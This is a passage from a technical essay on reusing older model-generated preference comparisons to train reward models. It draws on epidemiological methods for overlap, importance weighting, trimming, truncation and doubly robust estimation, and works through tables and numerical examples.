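A language model computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that every response has a positive probability under the old model, so the importance weight of a pair always exists. This is true if the developer samples from the full softmax distribution, but many developers don't. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both give all other tokens a probability of zero, so a response that contains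 even one excluded token also has a probability of zero.

Suppose the old model used top-p sampling, and the excluded tokens held 1% of the probability at each step. The developer then switches to sampling from the full distribution without changing the model. The probability that a new 200-token response contains none of the excluded tokens is $0.99^{200}$ = 13%, and the probability that both responses in a pair contain none is 1.8%. The other 98% of new pairs could not have appeared in the old log.

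The old model must be able to produce every response that the current model can, but the reverse is not necessary. An old response that the current model cannot produce does no harm, because it gets a weight of zero and drops out. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, note a similar one-sided condition for estimating a treatment's effect on the people who received it.

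Length limits and vocabularies also create structural zeros, which are responses the old model had no chance of producing. A log from a model with a limit of 1,000 tokens cannot contain a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, and a model whose vocabulary lacks the marker for a tool call cannot produce that marker. Other responses were possible but so unlikely that they are practically absent from the old data. An early chat model, for example, could have written a long, correct proof only through a series of lucky samples. For both kinds of response, the developer has to collect new comparisons or rely on the reward model to extrapolate.

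### Effective sample size for long responses

Even when the old model could have written every response, small differences between the models add up over the length of a text. The log of a pair's importance weight is the sum of the log probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose that these ratios are independent and have the same standard deviation $s$, and that their sum follows a normal distribution. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the variance of the log weight is then

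$$v = 400\,s^2.$$

The weights average exactly 1 over the old model's output, so the mean of the log weight is $-v/2$. The average squared weight is $e^{v}$, so the effective sample size is $e^{-v}$ times the number of logged responses.

| Standard deviation per token, $s$ | Variance of the log weight | Median weight | Effective share of the log | Effective records out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
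| 0.05 | 1 | 0.61 | 37% | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.14 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.0003 | 0.00001% | 0.001 |

An $s$ of 0.1 means that the two models' token probabilities typically differ by about 10%. This is a small change for a new model version, yet it leaves less than 2% of the log's precision. Longer responses reduce it further. Even with an $s$ of 0.05, a pair of 2,000-token responses has a log-weight variance of 10 and an effective share of 0.005%.

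The assumptions are rough. Two models may agree almost perfectly on most tokens and differ sharply on a few, such as the first word of an answer. If the differences within a response tend to go in the same direction, the variance is larger than $400s^2$. Because many tokens are added up, the normal distribution describes typical weights fairly well, but the effective sample size depends mostly on the largest weights, where the approximation is least reliable.

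A weaker result holds without these assumptions. The average squared weight over old pairs equals the average weight over new pairs, which is at least $e^{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the new pairs from the old ones. The effective share therefore cannot exceed $e^{-K}$. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports divergences of 27 to 69 between trained models and their starting points in summarisation experiments, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. If the starting model had written the old pairs and the trained model the new ones, a divergence of 27 per summary would mean 54 per pair, and the effective share would be at most about $3.5 \times 10^{-24}$.

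Weighting whole responses exactly is therefore unworkable after that much training. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times as likely counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed.

### Why longer texts overlap less

D'Amour and colleagues explain why overlap becomes harder to achieve as data gain dimensions. They study patients with many recorded characteristics, but the same mathematics applies to texts with many tokens. When old and new pairs are mixed in equal numbers, strict overlap means that every pair has a probability between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ of having come from the new model. With $\eta = 0.1$, no importance weight can exceed 9.

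Strict overlap limits the total KL divergence between old and new pairs to

$$(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

which is 1.76 for $\eta = 0.1$, however long the texts are. The total is also the sum of what each token adds, given the tokens before it. A pair with 400 tokens can therefore afford an average of only 0.0044 per token. In the calculation above, an $s$ of 0.1 already corresponds to 0.005.

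Epidemiologists usually want more detail about patients so that they can adjust for every relevant difference between them, but recording more detail makes overlap less plausible. Developers have a similar problem with the full text of responses, which contains everything a judge might respond to but also small habits of wording that identify the model.

### Coverage conditions in preference learning

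In reinforcement learning theory, positivity takes the form of a bound on the concentrability coefficient, the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the policy of interest and $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the data. The coefficient is infinite if a response has positive probability under $\pi$ but zero probability under $\mu$, which is a structural violation of positivity. A finite but very large coefficient indicates a practical violation.

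Song and colleagues compare two versions of this condition. Global coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. Because a policy could always write the same response, the data source must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$, which corresponds to the epidemiologists' $\varepsilon$. This requirement is extreme for text. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of one half, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{60}$. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

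DPO provably needs global coverage for any guarantee of performance. In one counterexample, the data cover only the first two of three possible responses, and DPO can lower the probabilities of both slightly below their ideal values. With $\beta = 1$ and an error of 0.1 in each implied reward, 9.5% of the probability moves to the third response, which nobody has judged and the reference policy never produces. The KL divergence from the reference policy then becomes infinite, but the DPO loss does not change because it depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the first two responses.

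Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. If no score exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, the KL penalty keeps the policy's divergence from the reference policy to at most $2R'/\beta$. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the local coefficient and $\epsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. The corresponding bound for DPO replaces $C_{\text{loc}}$ with the global coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, but it can still be enormous, because a policy with a modest average divergence may make a few responses vastly more likely than the reference policy does.

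These results assume that the reference policy wrote the comparisons. In continual training, an older model wrote them, and the reference is often the latest version. The KL penalty then keeps the policy near the latest version, which may itself be far from the data. The ratio that matters is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

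and the penalty controls only the first factor. The advantage of the reward-model route therefore shrinks as the log ages, unless the reward model generalises beyond the old responses.

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on stored comparisons with the DPO loss but samples fresh responses, which need no judgements, to compute a KL penalty. On summarisation, HyPO reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 and raised the win rate from 42% to 46% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and raised the win rate from 44% to 50% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. HyPO still won less often than online reinforcement learning, and they accept that coverage may not explain the whole difference.

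Mixing some current comparisons into the log restores overlap. If a tenth of the log comes from the current model, any pair is at least a tenth as probable in the pooled log as in the current model's output, so no weight exceeds 10. The expected effective share is at least 10%, the same share the developer would get by keeping only the new comparisons. To compute these weights, the developer needs each pair's probability under every model version in the log.

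### Overlap in features

If judges' choices depend only on a few properties of a response, such as accuracy and length, it may be enough for the old and current models' responses to overlap in those properties. D'Amour and colleagues make this argument with a prognostic score, which summarizes everything about a patient that is relevant to the outcome. Treated and untreated patients may overlap in this score even when their full records do not.

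Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the idea to reward models. Ordinary positivity would require every prompt and pair of responses to have a chance of appearing in the data. They replace it with two assumptions: a set of underlying features determines the reward (latent sufficiency), and every combination of those features can occur (latent positivity). A developer could then predict the judgement on a new pair from old pairs with the same features. Latent positivity can also fail. For example, complete answers are rarely brief, so a log may contain little evidence about answers that are both complete and brief.

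The test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. A reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters determined the label for each pair. Reward models were then trained on sets in which the two features were correlated to different degrees, using only the texts and labels, not the feature scores.

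| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy in the first row barely falls, so a test on held-out pairs from the old log would hardly reveal the problem. On pairs where the features disagree, accuracy drops by almost seven points as the training correlation rises. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so correlations high enough to do damage are realistic. A new model version could cause such a shift by more often declining requests truthfully, because those responses are truthful but don't follow the instructions. The experiment simulated the shift by selecting pairs and did not compare successive models.

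Their second experiment used a dataset in which some prompts test helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the labeller's objective always matched the prompt type in the training data, all three reward models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness prompt judged for helpfulness. Accuracy rose as they added mismatched examples. One model had an extra training term that discouraged its internal features from revealing the labeller's objective. This helped when the objective and prompt type were strongly but not perfectly related. An old log similarly lacks some combinations of prompts and guidelines if annotators judged all the early prompts under one set of guidelines and all the later ones under another.

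Theory can also express overlap in terms of the reward model's errors. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a generalised coverage coefficient, the smallest $C$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\Delta(x,y)^2\big]$$

holds for every reward function the developer might fit. Here $\Delta$ is the function's error, after subtracting each reward's average over the old responses to the same prompt. The coefficient can be finite even when the largest probability ratio is infinite.

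Suppose the old responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and the current ones have lengths 4 and 5, with each length equally common within its group. No length occurs in both groups, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. If the reward is linear in length and its slope is wrong by $\delta$, the error is $\delta$ times the distance from the old average length of 2. The mean squared error is $0.67\delta^2$ on the old responses and $6.5\delta^2$ on the current ones, so $C$ is about 9.75. Under the error bound that *Beyond RLHF* derives for a likelihood fit, roughly ten times as many comparisons would make up for a $C$ of this size.

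The bound assumes that the true reward is among the functions the developer might fit, so it does not apply if the developer fits a straight line but judges like medium lengths best. If the developer instead fits a separate reward for each length, the old comparisons contain no information about lengths 4 and 5, and $C$ becomes infinite.

A simulation by Song and colleagues shows how training can affect responses that are missing from the preference data. They first described 100 responses by 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, although it was not among those 50. They then used 500 responses with no shared features and comparisons covering half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though the comparisons gave no evidence about the quality of those responses.

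### Diagnostics for an old log

A developer can first check the old model's settings (sampling method, length limit, vocabulary and available tools), which reveal structural gaps without any calculation. The next step is to compute the importance weights, which requires the logged response probabilities. The average weight over the old log should be close to 1. A much lower average means the log lacks pairs that are common in the current model's output.

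The effective sample size can be far too high, because it uses only the records in the log. To check the largest weights more closely, the developer fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The Pareto $k$ statistic measures how slowly this distribution's tail thins out. The fitted distribution has infinite variance when $k$ is 0.5 or more, and its mean is also infinite when $k$ is 1 or more. A common rule treats weighted estimates as unreliable when $k$ is above 0.7.

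The developer can also test for overlap with a classifier, which does not require logged probabilities. The developer trains it to tell old pairs from current ones and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs, half of them old. D'Amour and colleagues prove that no classifier can be more accurate than $1-\eta$ if strict overlap holds.

The next table gives approximate results for 10,000 old pairs. The first three logs follow the normal calculation above. In the fourth, 30% of the current model's responses use a tool that the old model lacked, and the rest have the same distribution as before.

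| Log | Average weight | Measured effective sample size | Pareto $k$ | Best possible classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.05$ | 1.0 | 3,700 | 0.3 | 69% |
| $s = 0.1$ | 1.0 | 300 | 0.7 | 84% |
| $s = 0.2$ | 0.5 | 10 | 1.4 | 98% |
| No tool use | 0.49 | 10,000 | None, as all weights are equal | 76% |

For $s = 0.2$, the measured effective sample size is about 10, although the theoretical value is 0.001. The pairs that would have the largest weights are so rare under the old model that none is in the log. In the log without tool use, the effective sample size is perfect, yet 51% of the current model's pairs involve at least one tool call and have no counterpart in the log. Petersen and colleagues warn that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance. Only the average weight and the classifier show the gap here.

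Classifier accuracy also limits how much data can survive trimming. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of pooled records with a probability between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most $(1-\text{accuracy})/\eta$. At 98% accuracy and $\eta = 0.1$, the developer could keep no more than about a fifth of the records. However, high accuracy does not prove that the old judgements are useless, because the classifier may have learned to detect an opening phrase that one model often uses but judges ignore. Repeating the test on properties that affect judgements, such as correctness, length and tone, gives a better idea of whether the reward model must extrapolate.

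Petersen and colleagues recommend the parametric bootstrap for measuring the resulting bias. To apply it to an old log, the developer fits a reward model, treats its scores as the truth and uses them to simulate new labels for the old pairs. The developer then trains a second reward model on the simulated labels and checks whether it recovers the first reward model's scores on the current model's responses. If it does not, the log is too sparse for that method of fitting. The test needs no new human judgements, but it cannot detect errors that the first reward model makes on responses outside the log.

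## Epidemiological studies of trimming, truncation and overlap weights

When old and current responses overlap poorly, a few records receive most of the weight. Epidemiologists have the same problem when some patients received a treatment they were very unlikely to get. Some of their remedies add bias to make the estimate steadier, while others change which patients the estimate describes. A developer can accept some bias but has less freedom to change which responses the estimate describes, because the reward model has to work on the current model's responses.

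### Remedies for extreme weights

Let $e$ be a patient's propensity score. The inverse probability weight is then $1/e$ for a treated patient and $1/(1-e)$ for an untreated one.

Percentile truncation caps the weights at a chosen percentile, usually the 99th or 95th. Analysts can also cap the propensity score itself. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, write the capped score as

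$$\max\big[\varepsilon,\ \min\{e,\,1-\varepsilon\}\big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no weight can exceed 20. The bias from truncation does not shrink as the sample grows, but the variance does, so in a large enough sample a fixed cut-off adds more error than it removes. Data-adaptive truncation therefore uses the sample to choose the cut-off. In its simplest form, which *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* traces to a 2008 paper by Cole and Hernán, the analyst truncates the weights step by step and observes how the estimate changes.

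In 2009, Crump and colleagues proposed trimming the sample by dropping everyone whose propensity score lies below a cut-off or above one minus that cut-off. They derived the cut-off that gives the most precise estimate and suggested 0.1 as a rule of thumb. Austin (2022), in *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, calculated the optimal cut-off in simulated samples of 1,000 patients. The median optimal cut-off was close to the rule of thumb, ranging from 0.094 to 0.131 depending on the overlap.

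In 2010, Stürmer and colleagues trimmed for a different reason, to reduce unmeasured confounding. A doctor who treats a patient against all the recorded indications may know something that the records omit, such as how frail the patient is. The method therefore removes the treated patients with the lowest propensity scores and the untreated patients with the highest.

Overlap weights avoid cut-offs by weighting each patient by the probability of receiving the other treatment, which is $1-e$ for a treated patient and $e$ for an untreated one. A treated patient with $e = 0.02$ has a weight of 0.98, compared with 50 under inverse probability weighting. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) shows that overlap weights give the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class that includes inverse probability weights. The weights can also make the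 average of each recorded characteristic exactly equal in the two groups, even in a small sample. They left no imbalance in any of Austin's 45 main scenarios.

### Changes in the population

An invented example shows how these remedies can give different answers. Half the patients have mild disease and half have severe. Doctors give a drug to 5% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones. The drug lowers the risk of death from 20% to 18% in mild cases and from 60% to 50% in severe cases.

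| Method | Risk with drug | Risk without drug | Estimated reduction (points) | Patients the answer describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 47.1% | 33.8% | −13.3 | None |
| Inverse probability weights | 34.0% | 40.0% | 6.0 | All patients |
| Trim scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | Severe cases only |
| Overlap weights | 44.9% | 53.6% | 8.7 | A mix with 84% severe cases |
| Cap scores at 0.1 and 0.9 | 39.3% | 39.5% | 0.1 | None |

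Without weights, the drug appears to kill people because doctors give it mostly to severe cases. Inverse probability weights, trimming and overlap weights each give a correct estimate of the drug's effect, but in different populations. Trimming leaves out all the mild cases. Overlap weights emphasize patients who were about equally likely to be treated or untreated, and these are often the patients a doctor wants to know about. Austin warns against choosing weights by how well their standard errors behave, because the choice also changes which effect is estimated.

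The drug lowers every patient's risk by at least 2 points, so the estimate from the capped scores is wrong for everyone. The cap halves the weight of treated mild cases and hardly changes the weight of untreated ones. After weighting, a third of the treated group has mild disease, compared with about half of the untreated group, so some of the original confounding remains. The example is extreme because the cap affects every treated mild case, whereas a cap at the 99th percentile affects few patients.

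Milder caps can still bias estimates when overlap is poor. In the 1,000 simulated datasets of *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, truncating the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, or at the 5th and 95th, made the estimated survival curves much less variable but moved them away from the true curve. The largest weights often belonged to untreated people of a type that usually received treatment, and these people were the main source of information about what happens to that type without treatment.

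### Trimming on real patient records

*Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* tested some of these remedies on the records of 11 million patients starting a drug for high blood pressure. It used 160 negative controls, which are conditions that neither drug in a comparison should affect, so any apparent effect on them is an error. Each propensity model included about 12,000 patient characteristics.

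Overlap weighting and inverse probability weighting with Crump trimming had the lowest rates of false findings, and both balanced the groups well. Stürmer trimming had the highest rate of false findings in all four databases. In one comparison, 10.8% of patients on metoprolol had a history of heart attack, compared with 2.1% of patients on lisinopril. Stürmer trimming and weighting reversed the gap, changing the figures to 10.2% and 15.0%. One-to-one matching brought them to 5.5% and 5.3%.

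The study attributes the failure to Stürmer trimming removing the patients who make a comparison possible. These are treated patients with low scores, who resemble the untreated group, and untreated patients with high scores, who resemble the treated group. In the invented example, removing the treated patients with the lowest scores would delete the only treated mild cases and leave thousands of untreated mild cases with no treated patients to compare them with.

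Old preference records with very large importance weights are in the same position, but Stürmer's motive is still somewhat relevant. A very large weight can be a sign of an error in the log, such as a wrong version number or a response that an editor rewrote. A developer can inspect the record and correct it, whereas a medical researcher can seldom find out what the doctor knew.

### Truncation as a repair for wrong weights

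Lee and colleagues asked whether truncation improves estimates or only hides a bad propensity model. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three scenarios. Each dataset had 500 people, about half of them treated, with ten characteristics recorded per person. Four characteristics influenced both treatment and outcome, three only the treatment, and three only the outcome. The true treatment effect was −0.4.

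They weighted by the odds. Each treated person had a weight of 1, and each untreated person had a weight of

$$\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

This makes the untreated group resemble the treated group. An untreated person with $e = 0.9$ counts as 9 people, and one with $e = 0.1$ counts as a ninth of a person. The scenarios differed in how the characteristics determined treatment. In the easiest, each characteristic had an additive effect. The hardest added ten interactions between characteristics and three squared terms. A logistic regression with only main effects leaves out all of these terms. Lee and colleagues compared this regression with three methods based on decision trees, and capped the weights at every percentile from the 99th down to the 50th.

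Without truncation, logistic regression had little bias in the easiest scenario, 17.7% in the middle one and 30.3% in the hardest, where the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 64% of the time. Capping the weights at the 95th percentile reduced the bias in the middle scenario to 7.8%. In the hardest scenario, capping at the 87th percentile reduced the bias to 6.5% and the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080.

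Truncation helped the tree methods much less. Random forests, which average many decision trees, improved from 11.6% to 9.0% at best. Boosted trees, which are fitted in sequence to correct earlier errors, did not improve in any scenario. Without truncation, they already performed about as well as logistic regression did with the best truncation. Truncating beyond the best level increased the bias substantially for every method, while the standard error kept falling. An analyst who looks only at the standard error would therefore truncate too much.

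Large weights alone do not explain these results. In the hardest scenario, the largest weight was 177 for random forests and 98 for logistic regression, yet truncation helped logistic regression far more. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem was wrong propensity scores, and they advise analysts to improve the propensity model before truncating the weights. They add that an analyst with no rule for the cut-off could choose the one that gives the result they want. The best percentile varied by scenario, and Lee and colleagues could identify it only because they had set the true effect in their simulations.

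### Truncation of correct weights

Truncation helps less when the weights come from a correct model. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* reports simulations of studies in which a risk factor affects who takes part but has no effect on the outcome. With fairly strong selection, in which each standard deviation of the risk factor multiplied the odds of taking part by 2.7, the typical unweighted estimate was −0.10. Weights from a correct model removed the bias. Capping them at the 99th percentile brought back a bias of −0.03, and capping them at the 95th brought back −0.07. Neither cap made the estimates noticeably more precise.

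When selection was extreme, with each standard deviation multiplying the odds by 7.4, truncating the weights was clearly worthwhile even though they were correct. Without truncation, the typical estimate was close to zero, but estimates had a standard deviation of 0.9 across datasets, which made the weights nearly useless. Capping the weights at the 99th percentile reduced the standard deviation to 0.13 and gave a bias of −0.12, compared with −0.29 without weights.

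In some of the same simulations, wrong weights did more harm than no weights. When only an unrecorded confounder affected who took part, but the weights were based on the risk factor, the unweighted estimates were unbiased. Weighting introduced a bias of 0.04 and raised the false positive rate from 5% to 12%.

Zhang and colleagues compared caps of 1% and 5% on the propensity score in samples of different sizes. The 1% cap never made an estimate less accurate than almost no cap did, and it consistently helped when the propensity model was correct. The 5% cap often helped in samples of 500 people, but in some scenarios it left a lasting bias, even with a correct propensity model. This bias raised the total error in samples of 5,000, so the acceptable amount of truncation falls as the sample grows.

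### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also predict outcomes directly from patients' characteristics. Doubly robust methods combine such an outcome model with weights and give an unbiased answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. The best-known version estimates the average outcome under treatment as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{T_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\big)\right].$$

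Here $\hat\mu(X_i)$ is the predicted outcome for person $i$ under treatment, $Y_i$ is the actual outcome, and $T_i$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for others. The first term averages the predictions over everyone, and the second corrects that average by the weighted average error among treated people. If the outcome model is right, the errors average out to zero and the weights hardly matter, while if the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions.

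A developer can use this method to estimate how often the current model's responses win when they have a certain property. Suppose a reward model predicts that the response with more citations wins 70% of current pairs. On old pairs, weighted to match the current model, the reward model's predictions are 15 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 55%. The method requires new pairs for the reward model to score, but no new judgements.

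In the first of Zhang and colleagues' two simulation studies, doubly robust estimates stayed nearly unbiased when only one of the two models (outcome or propensity) was wrong. The outcome model alone was biased by up to 0.31 when it was wrong, and weights alone were biased by up to 0.23 when the propensity model was wrong. When both models were correct, the outcome model alone was the most accurate, which agrees with the theory that a correctly specified reward model needs no weights.

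The results were less consistent when both models were wrong. In the first study, the two errors partly cancelled, and the doubly robust methods did better than either model alone. In the second, the doubly robust method in the formula above did worse than either model alone. The most reliable alternative was to fit the outcome model with weights and then average its predictions without weights, so that extreme weights affect the answer only through the fitted model. Ackermann and colleagues' method has the same structure, since it weights the comparisons to fit the reward model and then uses the model's scores without weights.

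Zhang and colleagues' study of school meals and body mass index in 2,330 children shows how much direct weighting can depend on the propensity model. With a simple propensity model, one form of inverse probability weighting estimated that school meals lowered the index by 1.5 points. With a model that included squared terms and interactions, it estimated an increase of 0.7. The weighted outcome model gave −0.06 and −0.28, neither distinguishable from zero. The more complex propensity model fitted the data better, yet it raised the number of children with scores outside 0.05 to 0.95 from 4 to 159. Extreme scores can therefore reflect real differences between groups, not only a bad model.

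### A target fixed from outside

Many medical researchers can redefine their target population when overlap is poor, but companies seeking public funding for a drug often cannot. A company may have patient records from its own trial of drug A against a standard treatment, but only published averages from a rival's trial of drug B against the same treatment. To compare A with B, it weights its own patients to resemble the rival's, again using the odds as weights. The rival's trial determines the target population, much as the current model determines the target for a developer reusing older preference data.

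*Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* simulates this situation with trials of 140 or 200 patients and no true difference between the drugs. With good overlap, capping the weights at the 95th percentile changed little. With poor overlap and 140 patients, it reduced the standard error from 0.77 to 0.56 but raised the bias from −0.04 to 0.16. The mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, still improved. With 200 patients, it fell from 0.46 to 0.26.

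If the bias stayed the same and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of patients, the gain from this cap would disappear at somewhere between 1,500 and 2,000 patients. Preference logs often hold a hundred thousand comparisons or more, so a cap at the 95th percentile would probably be too strict for a log with similar overlap. Where the overlap is worse, stricter caps can help in larger logs too.

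The simulation also gives a reason to adjust weights that are already exact. In a randomised trial, every patient has a known propensity of 50%, but one group may still contain more severe cases by chance. Estimating the propensity from the patients' characteristics corrects for this. With good overlap and 140 patients, it reduced the standard error from 0.52 to 0.39 without adding bias. Truncation reduced the standard error by less.

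The equivalent for a preference log is calibration, in which the developer changes the exact weights as little as possible until the weighted old responses match the current ones in average length, refusal rate or other properties that judges notice. This is impossible if the current average for a property lies outside the range of the old responses. In one simulated dataset, every patient in the company's trial was below the rival trial's average on one characteristic, so no set of positive weights could make the averages equal.

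### Known and estimated weights in a preference log

If the developer stored the old model's response probabilities, the importance weights are exact, apart from changes in prompts and selection rules. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, truncation helped mainly by correcting wrong weights, which exact weights don't need. But truncation can still reduce variance, because exact weights for long responses can be as unstable as those in the simulations with extreme selection.

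If nobody stored the probabilities, the classifier that tests for overlap can also supply the weights. When it gives an old pair a probability $e$ of being current, its estimated importance weight is

$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{e}{1-e},$$

where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of old and current pairs in the classifier's training data. Apart from the constant in front, this is the odds weight that Lee and colleagues studied, with current pairs in place of treated people and old pairs in place of untreated people. Their warning about wrong propensity models therefore applies directly. Suppose a certain kind of pair has a true probability of 95% and the classifier reports 99%. With equal numbers of old and current pairs, the weight becomes 99 when it should be 19. A cap at 20 would happen to repair this, but it would also cut correct weights of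 50. Improving the classifier, and checking on held-out pairs that its stated probabilities are accurate, solves the problem at its source.

Crump trimming suits an old log only at the low end of the importance weights. With equal numbers of old and current pairs, keeping propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 means keeping weights between 1/9 and 9. Dropping old pairs with weights below 1/9 loses little, because such pairs make up at most 11% of the current model's output, even if they fill almost the entire old log. Dropping pairs with weights above 9 can lose far more, because they can make up nearly all of the current model's output.

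In medicine, trimming at the upper end restricts the analysis to patients who might have received either treatment. For a developer, it would restrict the analysis to responses that both the old and new models commonly produce, which leaves out most of what has changed between them.

Developers can test their choice of cut-off more directly than epidemiologists can. Lee and colleagues found the best percentile by comparing estimates with the true effect, which is unknown in real studies. A developer can collect new judgements on the current model's pairs, train reward models with several different cut-offs, and keep the one that predicts these judgements best. With 1,000 new comparisons, if two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a bad cut-off but too large to choose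 between two similar ones.

### Relative importance weights

A relative importance weight limits the influence of each record without a cut-off. It replaces the old model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of old and new:

$$w_a = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{a\,\pi_{\text{old}} + (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities of the whole pair under the two models. With $a = 1$ this is the ordinary importance weight, and with $a = 0$ every record has a weight of 1. For any $a$ below 1, the denominator is at least $(1-a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}$, so

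$$w_a \le \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ no weight exceeds 2, and with $a = 0.9$ none exceeds 10.

These weights are closely related to overlap weights. Suppose a share $a$ of a pooled set of pairs is old and a share $1-a$ is current. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given pair is current is

$$e = \frac{(1-a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}}{a\,\pi_{\text{old}} + (1-a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}} = (1-a)\,w_a.$$

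The overlap weight of an old pair is its probability of belonging to the other group, which is also $e$. Relative importance weights and overlap weights therefore differ only by a constant factor on old pairs, and this factor does not change the best-fitting reward model.

A developer with a classifier can thus use its output as a weight without converting it to odds. This makes the weights less sensitive to the classifier's errors. If the classifier outputs 99% instead of 95%, the odds weight rises from 19 to 99, but the overlap weight rises only from 0.95 to 0.99.

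The next table shows the drawback of this stability. It uses the normal approximation for pairs of 200-token responses, assuming the two models' token probabilities typically differ by about 10%. The average log ratio is the mean of $\ln(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over the weighted logged pairs. It is −2 for pairs sampled from the old model and +2 for pairs sampled from the current model.

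| Weights on the old log | Largest possible weight | Average log ratio | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −2.0 | 100% |
| Relative, $a = 0.5$ | 2 | 0.0 | 45% |
| Relative, $a = 0.9$ | 10 | +0.9 | 21% |
| Truncated at 10 | 10 | +1.1 | 15% |
| Full importance weights | No limit | +2.0 | 1.8% |

With $a = 0.5$, the log keeps 45% of its precision but moves only halfway from the old model to the current one. With $a = 0.9$, it moves about 70% of the way. Truncation at 10 gives a similar compromise, so relative weights are not clearly better than truncation when the probabilities are known. Their advantage is greater when a classifier has to estimate the probabilities.

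On a log that contains only old pairs, these weights therefore target a population between those of the two models. If a share $1-a$ of the log comes from the current model, $w_a$ is the exact importance weight for the pooled log, and the target is still the current model's population.

### Limits of the analogy

Confounding in preference data differs from confounding in medical studies. A doctor's choice of treatment depends on the patient's health, which also affects survival, so an unadjusted comparison of treatments is misleading even within the study population. A judge usually sees only the prompt and the two responses, so nothing hidden links the choice of pair to the judgement. A change in labelling guidelines when the developer releases a new model would be closer to unmeasured confounding.

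Overlap is also much better in most of the medical simulations than for the pairs in the table above. Austin measured it by the probability that a random treated patient has a higher propensity score than a random untreated one, which is 0.5 with perfect overlap and 1 with none. The hardest scenario reached 0.87. For the pairs in the table, the probability is 0.92, although the two models differ only slightly on each token. Austin found that the standard errors from untrimmed inverse probability weights were too small at 0.85 or more, so a developer should not rely on the usual standard errors for weights this extreme.

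Inverse probability weighting estimates an average without a model of the outcome, whereas a reward model learns features that apply across many kinds of response. An old comparison of two poems may have almost no weight under a current model that mostly writes software, but the reward model can still learn from it to recognise a factual error or an ignored instruction. Removing the comparison may therefore hurt the reward model more than its small weight suggests. Sharing features across kinds of response can also do harm, as in the length log.

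The most important difference is how the estimate is used. A medical study usually wants one average effect, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Developers train a policy on individual scores, so one kind of overrated response can be enough to cause overoptimisation. Suppose 1% of the current model's responses have a property that the reward model greatly overrates. These responses barely change the model's average score. But if the developer draws 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the property, and the developer will probably keep such a response.

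## Experiments on keeping, sampling or discarding old comparisons

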